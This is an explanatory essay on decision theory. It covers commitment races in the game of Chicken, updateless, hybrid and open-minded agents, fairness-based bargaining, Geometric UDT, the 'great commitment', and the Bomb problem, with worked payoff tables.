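Just thinking about him can put her in the same position. Kokotajlo says "first" and "later" are about what each side has learned about the other when it decides, not really about clock time. If she works out that he is going to dare, she will want to swerve, just as if she had seen him throw out the wheel. If he can predict that she will work it out, he has a reason to dare. Soto adds that an agent can learn something about the other player that it will regret knowing, even by thinking about the basic incentives of a game. She is therefore under pressure to commit before she has thought much about him, when she is also most likely to misjudge him.

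The other driver can protect himself by wearing a blindfold, since a discarded steering wheel influences only someone who knows about it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains anything by throwing away a steering wheel. But wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, because the driver then has to act on what he already believed. If he believed the first driver would probably swerve, he drives straight, and they crash if she has thrown away her wheel.

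### When a hybrid enters the race

A hybrid can commit as soon as it foresees the meeting. It can also wait, see whether the other driver has committed, and respond. Suppose that if both wait, they agree to swerve and bind themselves to the agreement. Her payoffs are then:

| | He has committed to daring, unknown to her | He is waiting to see what she does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She commits to daring | 0 | 4 |
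| She waits and responds | 1 | 3 |

These are the payoffs of Chicken again, so by foreseeing the game the two players have only moved it to an earlier date. She should commit if she thinks the chance that he is waiting is above 0.5, and he reasons the same way about her.

She might try to find out whether he has committed before she commits herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that he already has. Committing at once is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to her. If she spends a day investigating, she can swerve if she finds that he has committed, but he may also commit during that day. If the chance of that is 5%, investigating is worth

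0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 4) = 3.28,

so she should investigate. If the chance is 10%, investigating is worth only 3.16, and she should commit immediately. The two options are equally good at about 8.3%.

The chance that he commits during the day also depends on what he knows about her. If he knows that she always investigates first, he can be sure of getting 4 by committing before she looks. Soto describes the same difficulty with a driver who dares only if the other driver doesn't. Once the other driver learns that this is her strategy, he will dare even if he would otherwise have been too cautious.

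A hybrid that only waits and responds therefore gets 3 from others who wait and 1 from anyone who has committed. If others know this, it will usually get 1. Kokotajlo thinks concern for reputation prevents this in most ordinary situations, because a child who hands over her lunch money invites more bullying. This protection fails when one meeting matters more than all later ones.

### Whether policy selection does better

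An updateless driver doesn't need to foresee the meeting. If her policy is to dare no matter what she learns, and a responsive driver knows this, he swerves and she gets 4. A hybrid that hadn't foreseen the meeting might get only 1 in the same position.

Soto and DiGiovanni point out what happens when two such drivers meet. Neither lets her choice depend on what the other demands, because that would weaken her bargaining position. They are therefore back in the original game, in which each has to choose without using any knowledge of the other's choice, and the outcome depends on their priors:

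| Her prior that he swerves | His prior that she swerves | Her payoff | His payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The two drivers may have started with different priors, and both priors may be inaccurate. Updatelessness can't make the priors compatible, even if it makes each driver follow hers consistently. Against a driver who is certain to dare, the updateless driver in the last row does worse than a hybrid that missed its chance to commit, because the hybrid swerves and gets 1.

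Which design does better on average depends on whom it meets. If a fraction w of drivers wait and respond, and the rest always dare, a driver who always dares averages 4w and one who responds averages 1 + 2w. If the more successful type becomes more common, the population settles at half of each type. Everyone then averages 2, and a quarter of all meetings end in a crash. Soto compares a driver who always dares to a gambler who stakes everything on the bets with the highest expected winnings and is likely to go broke sooner than a more cautious one. But he thinks responsive agents might lose most of their resources to those who exploit them, so he leaves open which type would survive.

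Exact copies who reason evidentially or functionally both swerve, just as they cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each gets 3. Neither needs to be updateless to do this. A weaker similarity may not be enough to make a driver swerve. For example, if she thinks the other driver will swerve with probability 0.8 if she swerves and 0.7 if she dares, she expects 2.6 from swerving and 2.8 from daring, so she dares.

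When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He writes that he is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

### Proving that one is updateless

Daring whatever happens helps an updateless driver only if the other driver believes that she will do it. Suppose he gives this probability u, and thinks that otherwise she would give way if he committed to dare and would agree to swerve if he swerved too. His expected payoff is 4(1 − u) from committing to dare and u + 3(1 − u) = 3 − 2u from swerving, so he commits if u is below 0.5. If he commits and she really is updateless, they crash.

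DiGiovanni gives some reasons why she might find it hard to convince him that she is updateless. Updating works well in the vast majority of decisions, so an agent would probably have to resist a strong tendency to do it here. She would also have to work out what would have looked best before she learned what she now knows. He can learn little from her everyday behaviour, because updateful and updateless agents usually act alike. Both would carry an umbrella on a rainy morning, for example. He also knows that an updateful driver would gain by pretending to be updateless.

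If he can read her code, he may be able to tell that she chooses policies using a fixed prior. But he also needs to know what that prior is and which policy it leads her to choose in this game.

A hybrid can make a narrower commitment that is easier to check. It could leave a deposit worth slightly more than 1, which it loses if it swerves. The hybrid then does better by daring than by swerving, even if the other driver also dares and they crash. The other driver only needs to understand the deposit, not how the hybrid makes all its decisions.

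### Whether capable agents would race at all

An updateless driver doesn't need to avoid information, as Yudkowsky pointed out in his reply to Soto, but she can still crash. Knowing that the other driver has committed helps her avoid a crash only if she swerves in response, and if her policy is to swerve when he commits, he has a reason to commit.

Yudkowsky also thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who has committed, because nobody would hurry to commit first if it earned nothing. He came to decision theory suspecting that two perfectly rational agents must have some alternative to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he recommends equal suspicion of the claim that such agents must race. DiGiovanni replies that the analogy is weak because agents who want to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma don't have to agree on how to divide anything.

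Kokotajlo agrees that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well. He is less confident that the AI systems people build will be that rational, since a system might get caught in a race to commit first while it is still young and unsophisticated. He also expects that programs will be able to make more devastating commitments than people can, by changing their own code.

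Wei Dai is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He thinks everyone may just try to win the race as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky replied by acknowledging a basic structural problem that he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

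DiGiovanni also expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how confident anyone can be of this. An agent with unusual values might think it worth risking a fight, and it might have to commit before it becomes very capable.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Yudkowsky proposes an answer for a game in which two players divide $10. Suppose the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky thinks $5 would be fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5.

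In Chicken, the fair result is presumably 3 each. If the other driver has committed to daring, the agent can swerve with a probability slightly below 3/4, so that the other driver averages slightly less than 3. If the other driver knows this in advance, he would rather agree that both swerve.

This method does worse for her than always swerving if he doesn't know about it, or knows and commits anyway. She then averages slightly less than 0.75 instead of 1, and they crash about a quarter of the time. If she is updateful and sees that his wheel is gone, she will want to swerve for certain, so she must bind herself to the lottery beforehand. He must also learn of her commitment before he makes his own, which brings back the problem of timing.

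If every driver used this method and had the same idea of fairness, nobody would gain by daring. DiGiovanni doubts this is likely enough to solve the problem. The method also works for a driver if her opponent chooses his policy as the best response to hers. But she avoids basing her policy on his to keep from being exploited, and he may do the same.

Soto notes that the other side can use the same tactic to defend its own idea of fairness. It could punish her more severely the further her idea was from its own, to give her a reason to change hers. He doesn't see why most capable agents would end up agreeing on whose idea to use.

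Honest disagreement can also cause losses. In the dispute over energy, the system that uses the Nash solution thinks the other should get 50 units, so it accepts the demand for 66.7 slightly less than 75% of the time. The system making the demand then averages just under 50 units, and the system using the Nash solution averages just under 25. They fight about a quarter of the time, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. This is still much better than committing to fight over every unfair demand.

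### Making ever worse counteroffers

An agent can offer a deal that is worse for both sides instead of refusing outright. Yudkowsky proposed this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, using a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Each player gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One player offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the other cooperates throughout, which would give him 14 and her 9. Although 9 is better than 8, Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, because otherwise everyone who can read her code will offer her only this deal.

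A smaller disagreement needn't end in constant defection. Suppose she thinks 12 each is fair, and he thinks she should get 11 and he should get 13. They could settle on 10 for her and 11 for him. Each then gets 1 less than the other considers fair, so the settlement doesn't reward either of them for insisting on their own idea of fairness. Both still do better than if they had always defected.

To find such a settlement, each player prepares a series of offers, starting with the one she considers fair. In Yudkowsky's example, she first offers 100 for each player, then 98 for her and 99 for the other player, then 96 and 98. Each step lowers her payoff more than his, but it lowers his too, so he can't gain by exaggerating his idea of fairness. If the players' ideas of fairness aren't too far apart, the two series should meet. *Cooperative Oracles* extends the idea to games with more players,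 each of whom has a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

A reply to Yudkowsky's post suggests a more generous settlement, in which each player gets what the other considers fair for them. Here she would get 11 instead of 10, and he would get 12 instead of 11. But he could then give her less out of spite, or threaten to do so, without reducing his own payoff. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, each unfair claim at least slightly reduces the payoff of the person who makes it.

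DiGiovanni objects that some players won't want to take part. If a driver in Chicken thinks there is a 90% chance the other will give way, he expects 3.6 from daring. He has no reason to join a procedure that is likely to give him 3 or less. He may also worry that joining will encourage the other driver to demand more, because she will know they can no longer crash.

She could promise to demand no more if he joins than she would if he stayed out. But to check this promise, he would have to know what she would have demanded in that case, which is harder than checking what she actually demands. DiGiovanni is more hopeful about safeguards that make a failed bargain less destructive, as surrogate goals do for threats, though he thinks these also need work to be credible and attractive to both sides.

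### Commitments that can still be withdrawn

The drivers could also use a system in which a commitment becomes binding only after a delay of, say, a minute. During that minute, they can check whether their commitments clash and withdraw them. The system records who committed first, and only the driver who committed second may make his final decision depend on the other driver's.

Suppose that one second into the race, she commits to daring. He does the same a second later, before hearing about her commitment. In the ordinary game, they would now crash. With the delay, he can instruct the system to withdraw his commitment if she keeps hers. She keeps it, so she gets 4 and he gets 1.

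Both drivers must submit their final decisions sealed, and nobody can read them until the minute is over. If they could announce their decisions earlier, they would race to do so. To discourage leaks, the system lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. So if one driver reveals her commitment too soon, the other has a reason to cancel it.

With more time, they may find an outcome they both prefer to the hasty one. If the payoffs are in money, both could swerve and he could pay her 1.5, leaving her with 4.5 and him with 1.5. Each would gain 0.5. For this to work, the system must allow her earlier commitment to depend on his later promise to pay.

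The delay doesn't stop people from hurrying to be first, since the first driver still has an advantage. It makes a crash less likely, but the later driver could still refuse to withdraw, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. A driver could also announce his decision publicly and pay a trustworthy agent to submit it without revealing the sealed message. The most serious difficulty is getting everyone to use the system, because a driver who can commit by throwing his steering wheel out of the window doesn't need it.

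### An easy solution and its author's doubts

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligences wouldn't need to rush. Each could think for as long as it liked about what to demand, provided it didn't simulate the other before committing. Neither side's threats could then influence the other, and both would have good reason to choose demands likely to be compatible.

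The post also describes a way to limit the damage if they demand slightly too much. Each side commits to a share of a pie before learning what the other has chosen. Suppose both demand 51%. Each then destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. If y is the percentage each finally gets,

y = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − y),

which gives y = 47. They have demanded 2% too much between them and lost 6% of the pie. The same rule would leave each with 35% if both demanded 55%, and with nothing if both demanded two thirds.

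The extra destruction discourages people from making large demands in the hope of meeting someone timid. Without it, someone would lose nothing by demanding 70%, since he would get all of it from a person who asked for 30% and would still get 49% from a person who asked for 51%.

The author soon became less confident. A day after publication, he added that the argument assumed both sides could choose their commitments without accidentally imagining each other too accurately, and gave it a 75% chance of working. Three days later, he reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do better by adding an exception under which she would give way, and so avoid a fight, to anyone who had committed without knowing that she would make the exception. This wouldn't encourage exploitation, because the exception wouldn't apply to anyone who had taken it into account.

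But if careful agents all add this exception, they will give way to anyone who committed before thinking about them, so the advantage returns to whoever thinks least before committing. The author still believes that penalties like those in the pie example could stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster, but no longer claims that avoiding the race is easy.

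## Commitments made before the agent understood the situation

The drivers in Chicken have a reason to commit before they have thought much, so they may later have to keep commitments they made in ignorance. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a version of counterfactual mugging that shows how costly this can become. The stranger asks for $100, and would have given the agent $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way and he had predicted that she would pay. She pays. A week later he asks for another $100, explaining that he is still using the first toss. He will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, he would have given her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid.

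An updateless agent pays every time, because under her prior each payment is always worth $4,950, as in Nesov's original game. After ten weeks she has paid $1,000, although she has known the result since the first week.

A hybrid agent who committed to pay once, before the coin was tossed, pays in the first week and then stops. When the stranger returns, no commitment covers his request, and she knows how the coin landed, so she keeps her money.

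| Weeks | Paid by the updateless agent | Paid by the hybrid | Prior value of the updateless agent's policy | Prior value of the hybrid's policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $100 | $49,500 | $4,950 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $100 | $495,000 | $4,950 |

The hybrid agent stops paying too early by the standard of her prior. If she had foreseen the later visits before the toss, she would have committed to paying for those too. The wording of her commitment also matters, because the broad promise that would cover dice and cards as well as coins would keep her paying forever in this case.

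Demski expects many people who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the stranger uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, though one commenter was content to pay every time. Demski's stronger argument is that an updateless agent may fail to learn.

### Possibilities the agent ruled out long ago

Suppose an agent's prior includes a world ruled by lizards, who reward her there if she would refuse the stranger on Earth. Demski gives this world a probability of 50%, in which case a reward above $4,950 is enough to make her refuse a single request on Earth. If its probability is 1%, the reward must exceed about $490,000. Years of evidence that she lives on Earth make no difference, because she never uses that evidence to lower the probability she gives to the lizard world. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior will contain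 many odd worlds like this one.

A commenter objected that any agent can start with a strange prior. Someone might believe that God rewards people after death for not eating apples, and therefore never eat one. The commenter argued that the remedy in both cases would be a more sensible prior. Demski replied that an updateful agent has other remedies, since evidence can make the strange hypothesis less probable and a designer can correct the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. For an updateless agent, only the original probability matters.

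The hybrid agent mostly avoids this problem because she has usually ruled out the lizards by the time she has heard of the stranger and can commit.

Demski also considers a compromise he calls Eventual Learning. The agent acts on the beliefs she would have had at some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward. If the date is always ten weeks in the past, she pays the stranger ten times and stops in the eleventh week, when her knowledge of the toss becomes old enough to use. If the stranger tosses a new coin every week, she keeps paying, because the latest result is always too recent.

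Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires this. Before the toss, such an agent would still want to bind herself to pay after the tenth week, which is the kind of inconsistency that updatelessness was meant to remove. Demski answers that nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent would leave herself unmodified, and he suspects that one with a very ignorant prior would modify herself.

### A driver Alice had not thought of

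An agent can also fail to think of a possibility at all. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies what should happen to a commitment when the agent's awareness grows, meaning that she thinks of something she had not considered. Ordinary updating cannot handle this because, as a comment on the same post points out, someone who is certain that either X or Y is true gives everything else probability zero, and conditioning on evidence can never raise a probability from zero. If she later thinks of a third possibility, Z, she needs a new prior.

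In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who moves first and predicts her perfectly. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. He dares if he foresees that she would respond by swerving, and swerves if he foresees that she would dare anyway. She therefore commits to dare no matter what he does, and expects to get 0.

The agent has not considered that some drivers dare regardless of what they predict she will do. Macé and colleagues call these drivers crazy, though the label also covers drivers who have simply mispredicted her. A more realistic equivalent might be a negotiator who has committed to an idea of fairness she has never come across. When the driver dares, which she had thought impossible, she realises that he might be crazy.

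If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and crashes. An open-minded agent replaces her prior whenever her awareness grows. The new prior covers all the possibilities she now knows of, and is the one she now thinks she should have held at the outset, the moment from whose standpoint she decided to be updateless. She then follows the policy that is best under this prior, among those consistent with what she has already done.

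Let c be the probability, under the revised prior, that the other driver is crazy. If Alice's policy is to dare no matter what he does, her expected payoff is −10c, because only a crazy driver will crash into her. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, her payoff is −1, because both kinds of driver will then dare. Open-minded Alice therefore swerves if c is above 10%.

| Revised prior for a crazy driver | Updateful Alice | Closed-minded Alice | Open-minded Alice |
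| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Swerves | Dares | Dares |
| 50% | Swerves | Dares | Swerves |

Updateful Alice swerves in both rows because the other driver is already driving at her, and swerving gives her −1 while crashing gives her −10. Open-minded Alice may use the sight of him only as a source of ideas, not as evidence that he is crazy. If c is 5%, she drives on into a crash she can see coming, because the same policy would have made a normal driver swerve.

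She has to estimate c as though she hadn't just seen him dare, which will be hard to do honestly. Macé and colleagues don't settle how she should do it. They suggest thinking about the processes that produce different kinds of driver, and they call it unrealistic to give both kinds equal probability, which would make c one half. Reverse Bayesianism, a proposal in the philosophical literature, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If she had given 60% to cautious drivers and 40% to bold ones, and now gives 10% to crazy ones, the others become 54% and 36%. She still needs another way to arrive at the 10%. Macé and colleagues also report the objection that a new possibility can be a reason to change the ratios between the old ones.

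### Ways out of a targeted commitment

A hybrid who has left a large deposit to make sure that she dares will also crash into the crazy driver. Like closed-minded Alice's prior, her commitment was fixed before she knew about such drivers, but it governs fewer of her decisions. Suppose one decision in 100 involves something an agent hadn't conceived of, and she loses 10 if she then keeps to the old plan. Over 1,000 decisions, an agent who never revises loses about 100. A hybrid with commitments covering 20 of those decisions loses about 2. That probably understates the hybrid's loss, because she makes commitments mainly for dealings with rivals, where surprises are more likely. If a fifth of those 20 decisions contain a surprise, she loses 40.

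She can reduce the loss further by including a way out in each commitment, such as an expiry date. If it expired after four weeks, even a carelessly worded promise to the stranger would cost her no more than $400. An expiry date also ends commitments that have become pointless, as a promise to carry an umbrella would if the umbrella maker went bankrupt.

However, another party can wait for the commitment to expire. The blackmailer with the $1,000 secret averages $95 from a victim he expects to pay. At 5% interest, waiting a year for her commitment to lapse costs him less than $5. She can renew it every year, and will want to as long as no threat has arrived. So he instead sends the threat the day before it expires and gives her a week to pay. To prevent this, her commitment must still apply after it expires to any threat made before then.

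Limiting a commitment's scope also keeps the agent from applying it to stakes she never had in mind. A driver who was thinking of dented bumpers might promise to dare only if her loss from a crash would be no more than 20. If the other driver knows this, he can load his car with petrol. Her promise then no longer applies, so she swerves and he avoids the crash. She does better to limit the commitment by something he can't change, such as the number of times she will pay for one toss of a coin.

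Neither an expiry date nor a limit on the stakes would have helped Alice, who met the crazy driver on the day and at the stakes she expected. She needed a clause releasing her if she thought of an important new possibility. But a normal driver can supply the idea himself, by sending her an article about crazy drivers or just by daring. How much he gains depends on what she does after her release:

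| Revised prior for a crazy driver | No release clause | Released to choose updatefully | Released to judge the plan again from the outset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 20% | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | −1 |

If the clause returns her to updating, any normal driver can make her swerve by mentioning a danger that hardly ever occurs. If she instead reassesses the plan by the rule of Macé and colleagues, the danger changes her choice only when it is likely enough that she should have allowed for it. A hybrid could arrange this by giving her deposit to a trustee, who would return it only if he thought she would not have made the commitment had she known of the new possibility. He would have to ignore everything else that had happened since she made it. A rival could still try to mislead the trustee, perhaps by paying a few people to drive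 recklessly in the week before the race.

A release clause also makes a commitment harder to believe. A hitchhiker who promises to pay "unless I think of something I hadn't considered" has the whole journey to look for a reason not to pay. If an otherwise 90% accurate driver can foresee a 10% chance that the hitchhiker will find an excuse, the promise is worth $79,910 less to the hitchhiker.

### Whether an open mind removes the trade-off

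Suppose c is 20%. Alice then gains 9 from openness whenever she meets a crazy driver, but loses 1 whenever she meets a normal one, who now dares because he knows that daring will change her mind. On average she gains 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. Macé and colleagues say that the normal driver exploits her open mind. They show that an agent whose awareness can grow cannot always both follow the best policy under her revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They also describe a variant that refuses to revise whenever revising would expose her, which in this example means always daring, but they prefer the exploitable version.

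Kokotajlo objected that this brings back the commitment race. If agents revise their priors when they see unexpected behaviour, others have a reason to force a revision by committing to something outrageous. One of the three replied that Alice would have wanted to swerve if she had thought of crazy drivers from the start, so she is no worse off than an agent who knew everything. Kokotajlo wasn't satisfied, because someone who gives in to threats could say the same.

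The reply shows that openness creates no new weakness, since a fully aware agent with the same prior would be just as easy to exploit. But the weakness may still be large, and a rival who can choose which ideas to plant will choose those that favour him.

Soto doubts that open-mindedness removes the trade-off between learning and keeping a strong bargaining position. He sees it as a way of exploring which partial commitments look beneficial given what we now know about game theory. Clifton replied that if an agent knows of specific and strong enough reasons why staying open-minded could harm her, the open-minded rule can itself require her to stop. If she knows of none, Clifton argued, she has no good reason to expect harm, so she may as well continue.

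This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a standard for choosing, but it doesn't answer Soto's point. Alice still gives up 1 to every normal driver for the chance to avoid the crazy ones. Macé and colleagues list conditions under which an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. Thinking again may take a lot of resources, or the agent may expect it to leave her with beliefs she doesn't now endorse. Other agents may also find a closed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

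### Not knowing which prior to use

Demski gives another reason for openness, which is that an agent may be unsure which prior she ought to have. He imagines designers who want a machine to act on humanity's prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. The machine will be able to find out which is right. If it instead acted forever on an even mixture of the two, the result might be catastrophic when judged by the right one, so the designers would want it to learn the answer and act on it. Demski thinks people are in the same position about their own priors.

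One critic replied that no general test can separate safe updates from dangerous ones, because somebody might punish an agent for revising her view of which prior to use. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen in the simple cases he wants to prove theorems about. He also suggested that an agent could accept the stranger's offer only some of the time, to get part of the benefit without giving up too much.

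He illustrates this with an agent who has $500 and expects five visits. Instead of averaging over the two results of the toss, she maximises the product of the wealth she would end up with in each:

| Payments | Wealth if she is asked to pay | Wealth if the coin lands the other way | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
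| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

She pays twice and then refuses. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy. He thinks of it as a bargain between two versions of her, one for each result, but the version who receives money has nothing to offer the version who pays.

His *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea into a definite rule. The agent divides her prior into hypotheses and works out what each could expect from the policy that an updateful agent would follow. This policy is the fallback. She then chooses the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses H, of

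V(π | H) − V(fallback | H),

where no hypothesis may do worse than it would under the fallback.

In Demski's example, a machine learns within three seconds of being switched on whether people value rainbows or puppies. The two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. People may care only about their own world, or they may care just as much about what the machine would have made if they had valued the other thing.

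| Policy | Prior value if people care only about their own world | Prior value if they care about both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Find out, then make what people value | 95 | 95 |

In the last column, an updateless machine makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. The geometric rule forbids this because the puppy hypothesis would get 0 instead of the 90 it gets from the fallback. Neither hypothesis can gain here unless the other loses, so the machine can stick to the fallback and make what people value.

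A commenter thought the machine should always make rainbows, since people who care equally about both worlds should want whichever is easier to produce. Demski agreed that this would follow if the even odds described what people value. But if the odds describe people's uncertainty about their own values, he thinks the machine should serve their true values.

The policy chosen by the geometric rule is the best one under some prior, which Demski calls fair, but it need not be best under the agent's actual prior. Her choice also depends on how she divides that prior into hypotheses. If the two results of the stranger's toss count as separate hypotheses, paying can only make her worse off under one of them, so she refuses even the first request. If they count as a single hypothesis about a fair coin, she pays every week.

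Demski acknowledges that the rule has another weakness when two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders. No policy can then be better than the fallback under both, so the product is never above zero. The rule gives the agent no reason to leave the fallback, even for a policy that would be better under every other hypothesis and worse under none. In a broad enough set, every hypothesis might have an opposite, and no improvement would be possible.

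### Staking less on one prior

Soto likens a driver who always dares to a reckless gambler, and suggests more generally that updateful agents may last longer because they stake less on their prior being right. The cautious gamblers in his comparison follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds on an event with a 60% chance. Staking everything each time gives her the highest expected wealth, about 6.2 times her starting money after ten bets, but also a 99.4% chance of having nothing left. Under the Kelly rule, she stakes a fifth of her money each time. Her expected wealth is only about 1.5 times what she started with, but she can't go broke, and with six wins and four losses she ends up 22% richer. Demski's agent with $500 also follows this rule, since maximising the product over two equally likely results is the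 same as maximising the expected logarithm.

Which agents survive better depends on whether survival is measured by the number of agents or by their wealth. Suppose 1,000 updateless agents and 1,000 updateful ones each have $500, and the stranger visits them all for five weeks. If he tosses a separate coin for each agent, about half of the updateless agents lose everything and the other half end up with $50,500 each. The updateful agents each still have $500. The updateful agents outnumber the updateless agents who have any money left by two to one, but the updateless agents own 98% of the wealth.

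If a single toss decides the outcome for every agent, all the updateless agents have an even chance of being ruined together. A mistake in a shared prior would have the same effect, so the survival argument is strongest where agents start with the same errors. These figures exclude what updateful agents would lose to rivals who exploit them, as in Chicken. A hybrid that had committed to exactly two payments would end up with either $300 or $20,500.

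## The Bomb problem: committing to every good policy at once

An agent's commitments cover only the kinds of situation she has thought of, however carefully she writes them. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes that an EDT agent also has to understand each choice fully before she learns the crucial fact. A single promise covering every situation would remove that need. In a comment on *Can you control the past*, an imaginary Alice proposes committing immediately to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Bob replies that they will probably never meet that exact problem, so they should commit for the whole class of such problems. Alice isn't sure she could keep a commitment she didn't understand rigorously.

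Schmied thinks she could. He calls this blanket promise the great commitment.

### From one promise to all of them

Schmied's argument in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* begins with a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. Everyone agrees that a potential victim should commit beforehand to refusing if she can. Many other situations, including Parfit's hitchhiker, also reward a commitment made in advance. Schmied argues that she should therefore commit now, before any of these situations arises, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to in each. She can't yet say what that includes, but he thinks she doesn't need to, because the commitment contains only what it would be good to commit to, which he calls tautological.

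Part of this really is a tautology. Let V(π) be the expected value of policy π under the beliefs she holds when she promises, and let π* be the policy with the highest value. Behaving updatefully from then on is also a policy, so

V(π*) ≥ V(behaving updatefully).

Judged by her present beliefs, binding herself to π* can't be worse than staying free. But she doesn't yet know what π* is, so she is promising to do whatever she later concludes π* was. This promise is sure to be at least as good as staying free only if making it has no direct downside, she later works out π* correctly, and other people respond to what she would do rather than to the promise itself.

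Readers of Schmied's essay questioned these conditions. One doubted that making the promise was worth his time, and worried about locking in a mistake that a more intelligent AI system could avoid later. Another pointed out that you can always imagine someone who punishes people for having made the promise. An agent may reasonably think such punishers are rare, but then her reason for promising depends on an estimate of whom she will meet and no longer holds by definition.

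Schmied answered the worry about mistakes by saying that she could decide she had never meant the promise if it turned out to require something crazy. This makes the promise safer but much weaker. When the blackmailer's letter arrives, refusing to pay $100 to avoid losing $1,000 looks crazy. A victim who can reinterpret her promise at that point will pay, and the blackmailer will foresee this. She can safely exclude from the promise only actions that would already have seemed crazy when she made it.

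### What the promise leaves out

One commenter observed that the great commitment would make him updateless only about things he learned afterwards. Let P be an agent's original prior and K everything she knows when she makes the commitment. She commits to the policy that is best under P(· | K), whereas a fully updateless agent follows the policy that is best under P. The two policies can differ when someone's treatment of her depends on what she would do if K were false.

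One example is a coin in counterfactual mugging that she has already seen land heads. The commenter's own example is an agent who tries to control whether she exists. Suppose an engineer builds only machines that he predicts will hand over their first $1,000. A machine will pay if it values existing at more than $1,000 and uses a prior on which it might never have existed. A machine that makes the great commitment after it is switched on already knows that it exists, so it gains nothing by promising to pay and keeps the money. The commenter was glad to avoid such conclusions, but found the resulting theory inelegant and thought that in other ways it didn't go far enough.

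The later she makes the promise, the more it leaves out. Someone who promises at forty keeps the benefit of everything she has learned by then, whereas a machine that promises in its first second keeps only what its designers gave it and is almost fully updateless from then on.

If the agent reasons causally, her promise also doesn't cover predictions based on scans taken before she made it. Yudkowsky commented that such an agent doesn't become an FDT agent and loses every commitment race. Schmied replied that these old scans hardly matter for people, but he didn't address commitment races.

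A hybrid who makes this promise no longer has a targeted commitment, because the promise applies to everything she will observe from then on rather than to a particular kind of situation. She can still update on most days, but only as a convenient way to work out which action follows from the policy she would have chosen. Whenever updating would lead to a different action, she has to follow the policy instead.

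### The bomb in the left box

The philosopher Will MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which updateful and updateless agents disagree badly. An agent must take one of two open boxes. She can see a bomb in the left box, which will kill her if she takes that box. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor with an error rate of one in 10²⁴ had predicted which box she would take if she saw a bomb in the left one. He put a bomb there if he predicted she would take the right box, and otherwise put nothing there. He died long ago, and she is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect.

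Let ε be 10⁻²⁴ and let L be the value she puts on her life, in dollars. If her policy on seeing a bomb is to go left, the left box is empty unless he errs, and taking an empty box costs nothing. She loses εL on average. If her policy is to go right, she pays $100 unless he errs, so she loses 100(1 − ε). Going left is the better policy when

εL < 100(1 − ε),

which is true unless L is above about 10²⁶. That is roughly a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year.

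The predictor needn't be nearly so accurate. If she values her life at $10 million, the average losses are:

| How often he errs | Policy of going left | Policy of going right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 1,000 | $10,000 | $99.90 |
| Once in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Once in 10 million | $1 | $100 |
| Once in 10²⁴ | $10⁻¹⁷ | $100 |

If eight billion people each faced this choice once a day and would all go right, together they would pay $800 billion a day. If they would all go left, they would pay nothing, and one of them would die about every 340 billion years.

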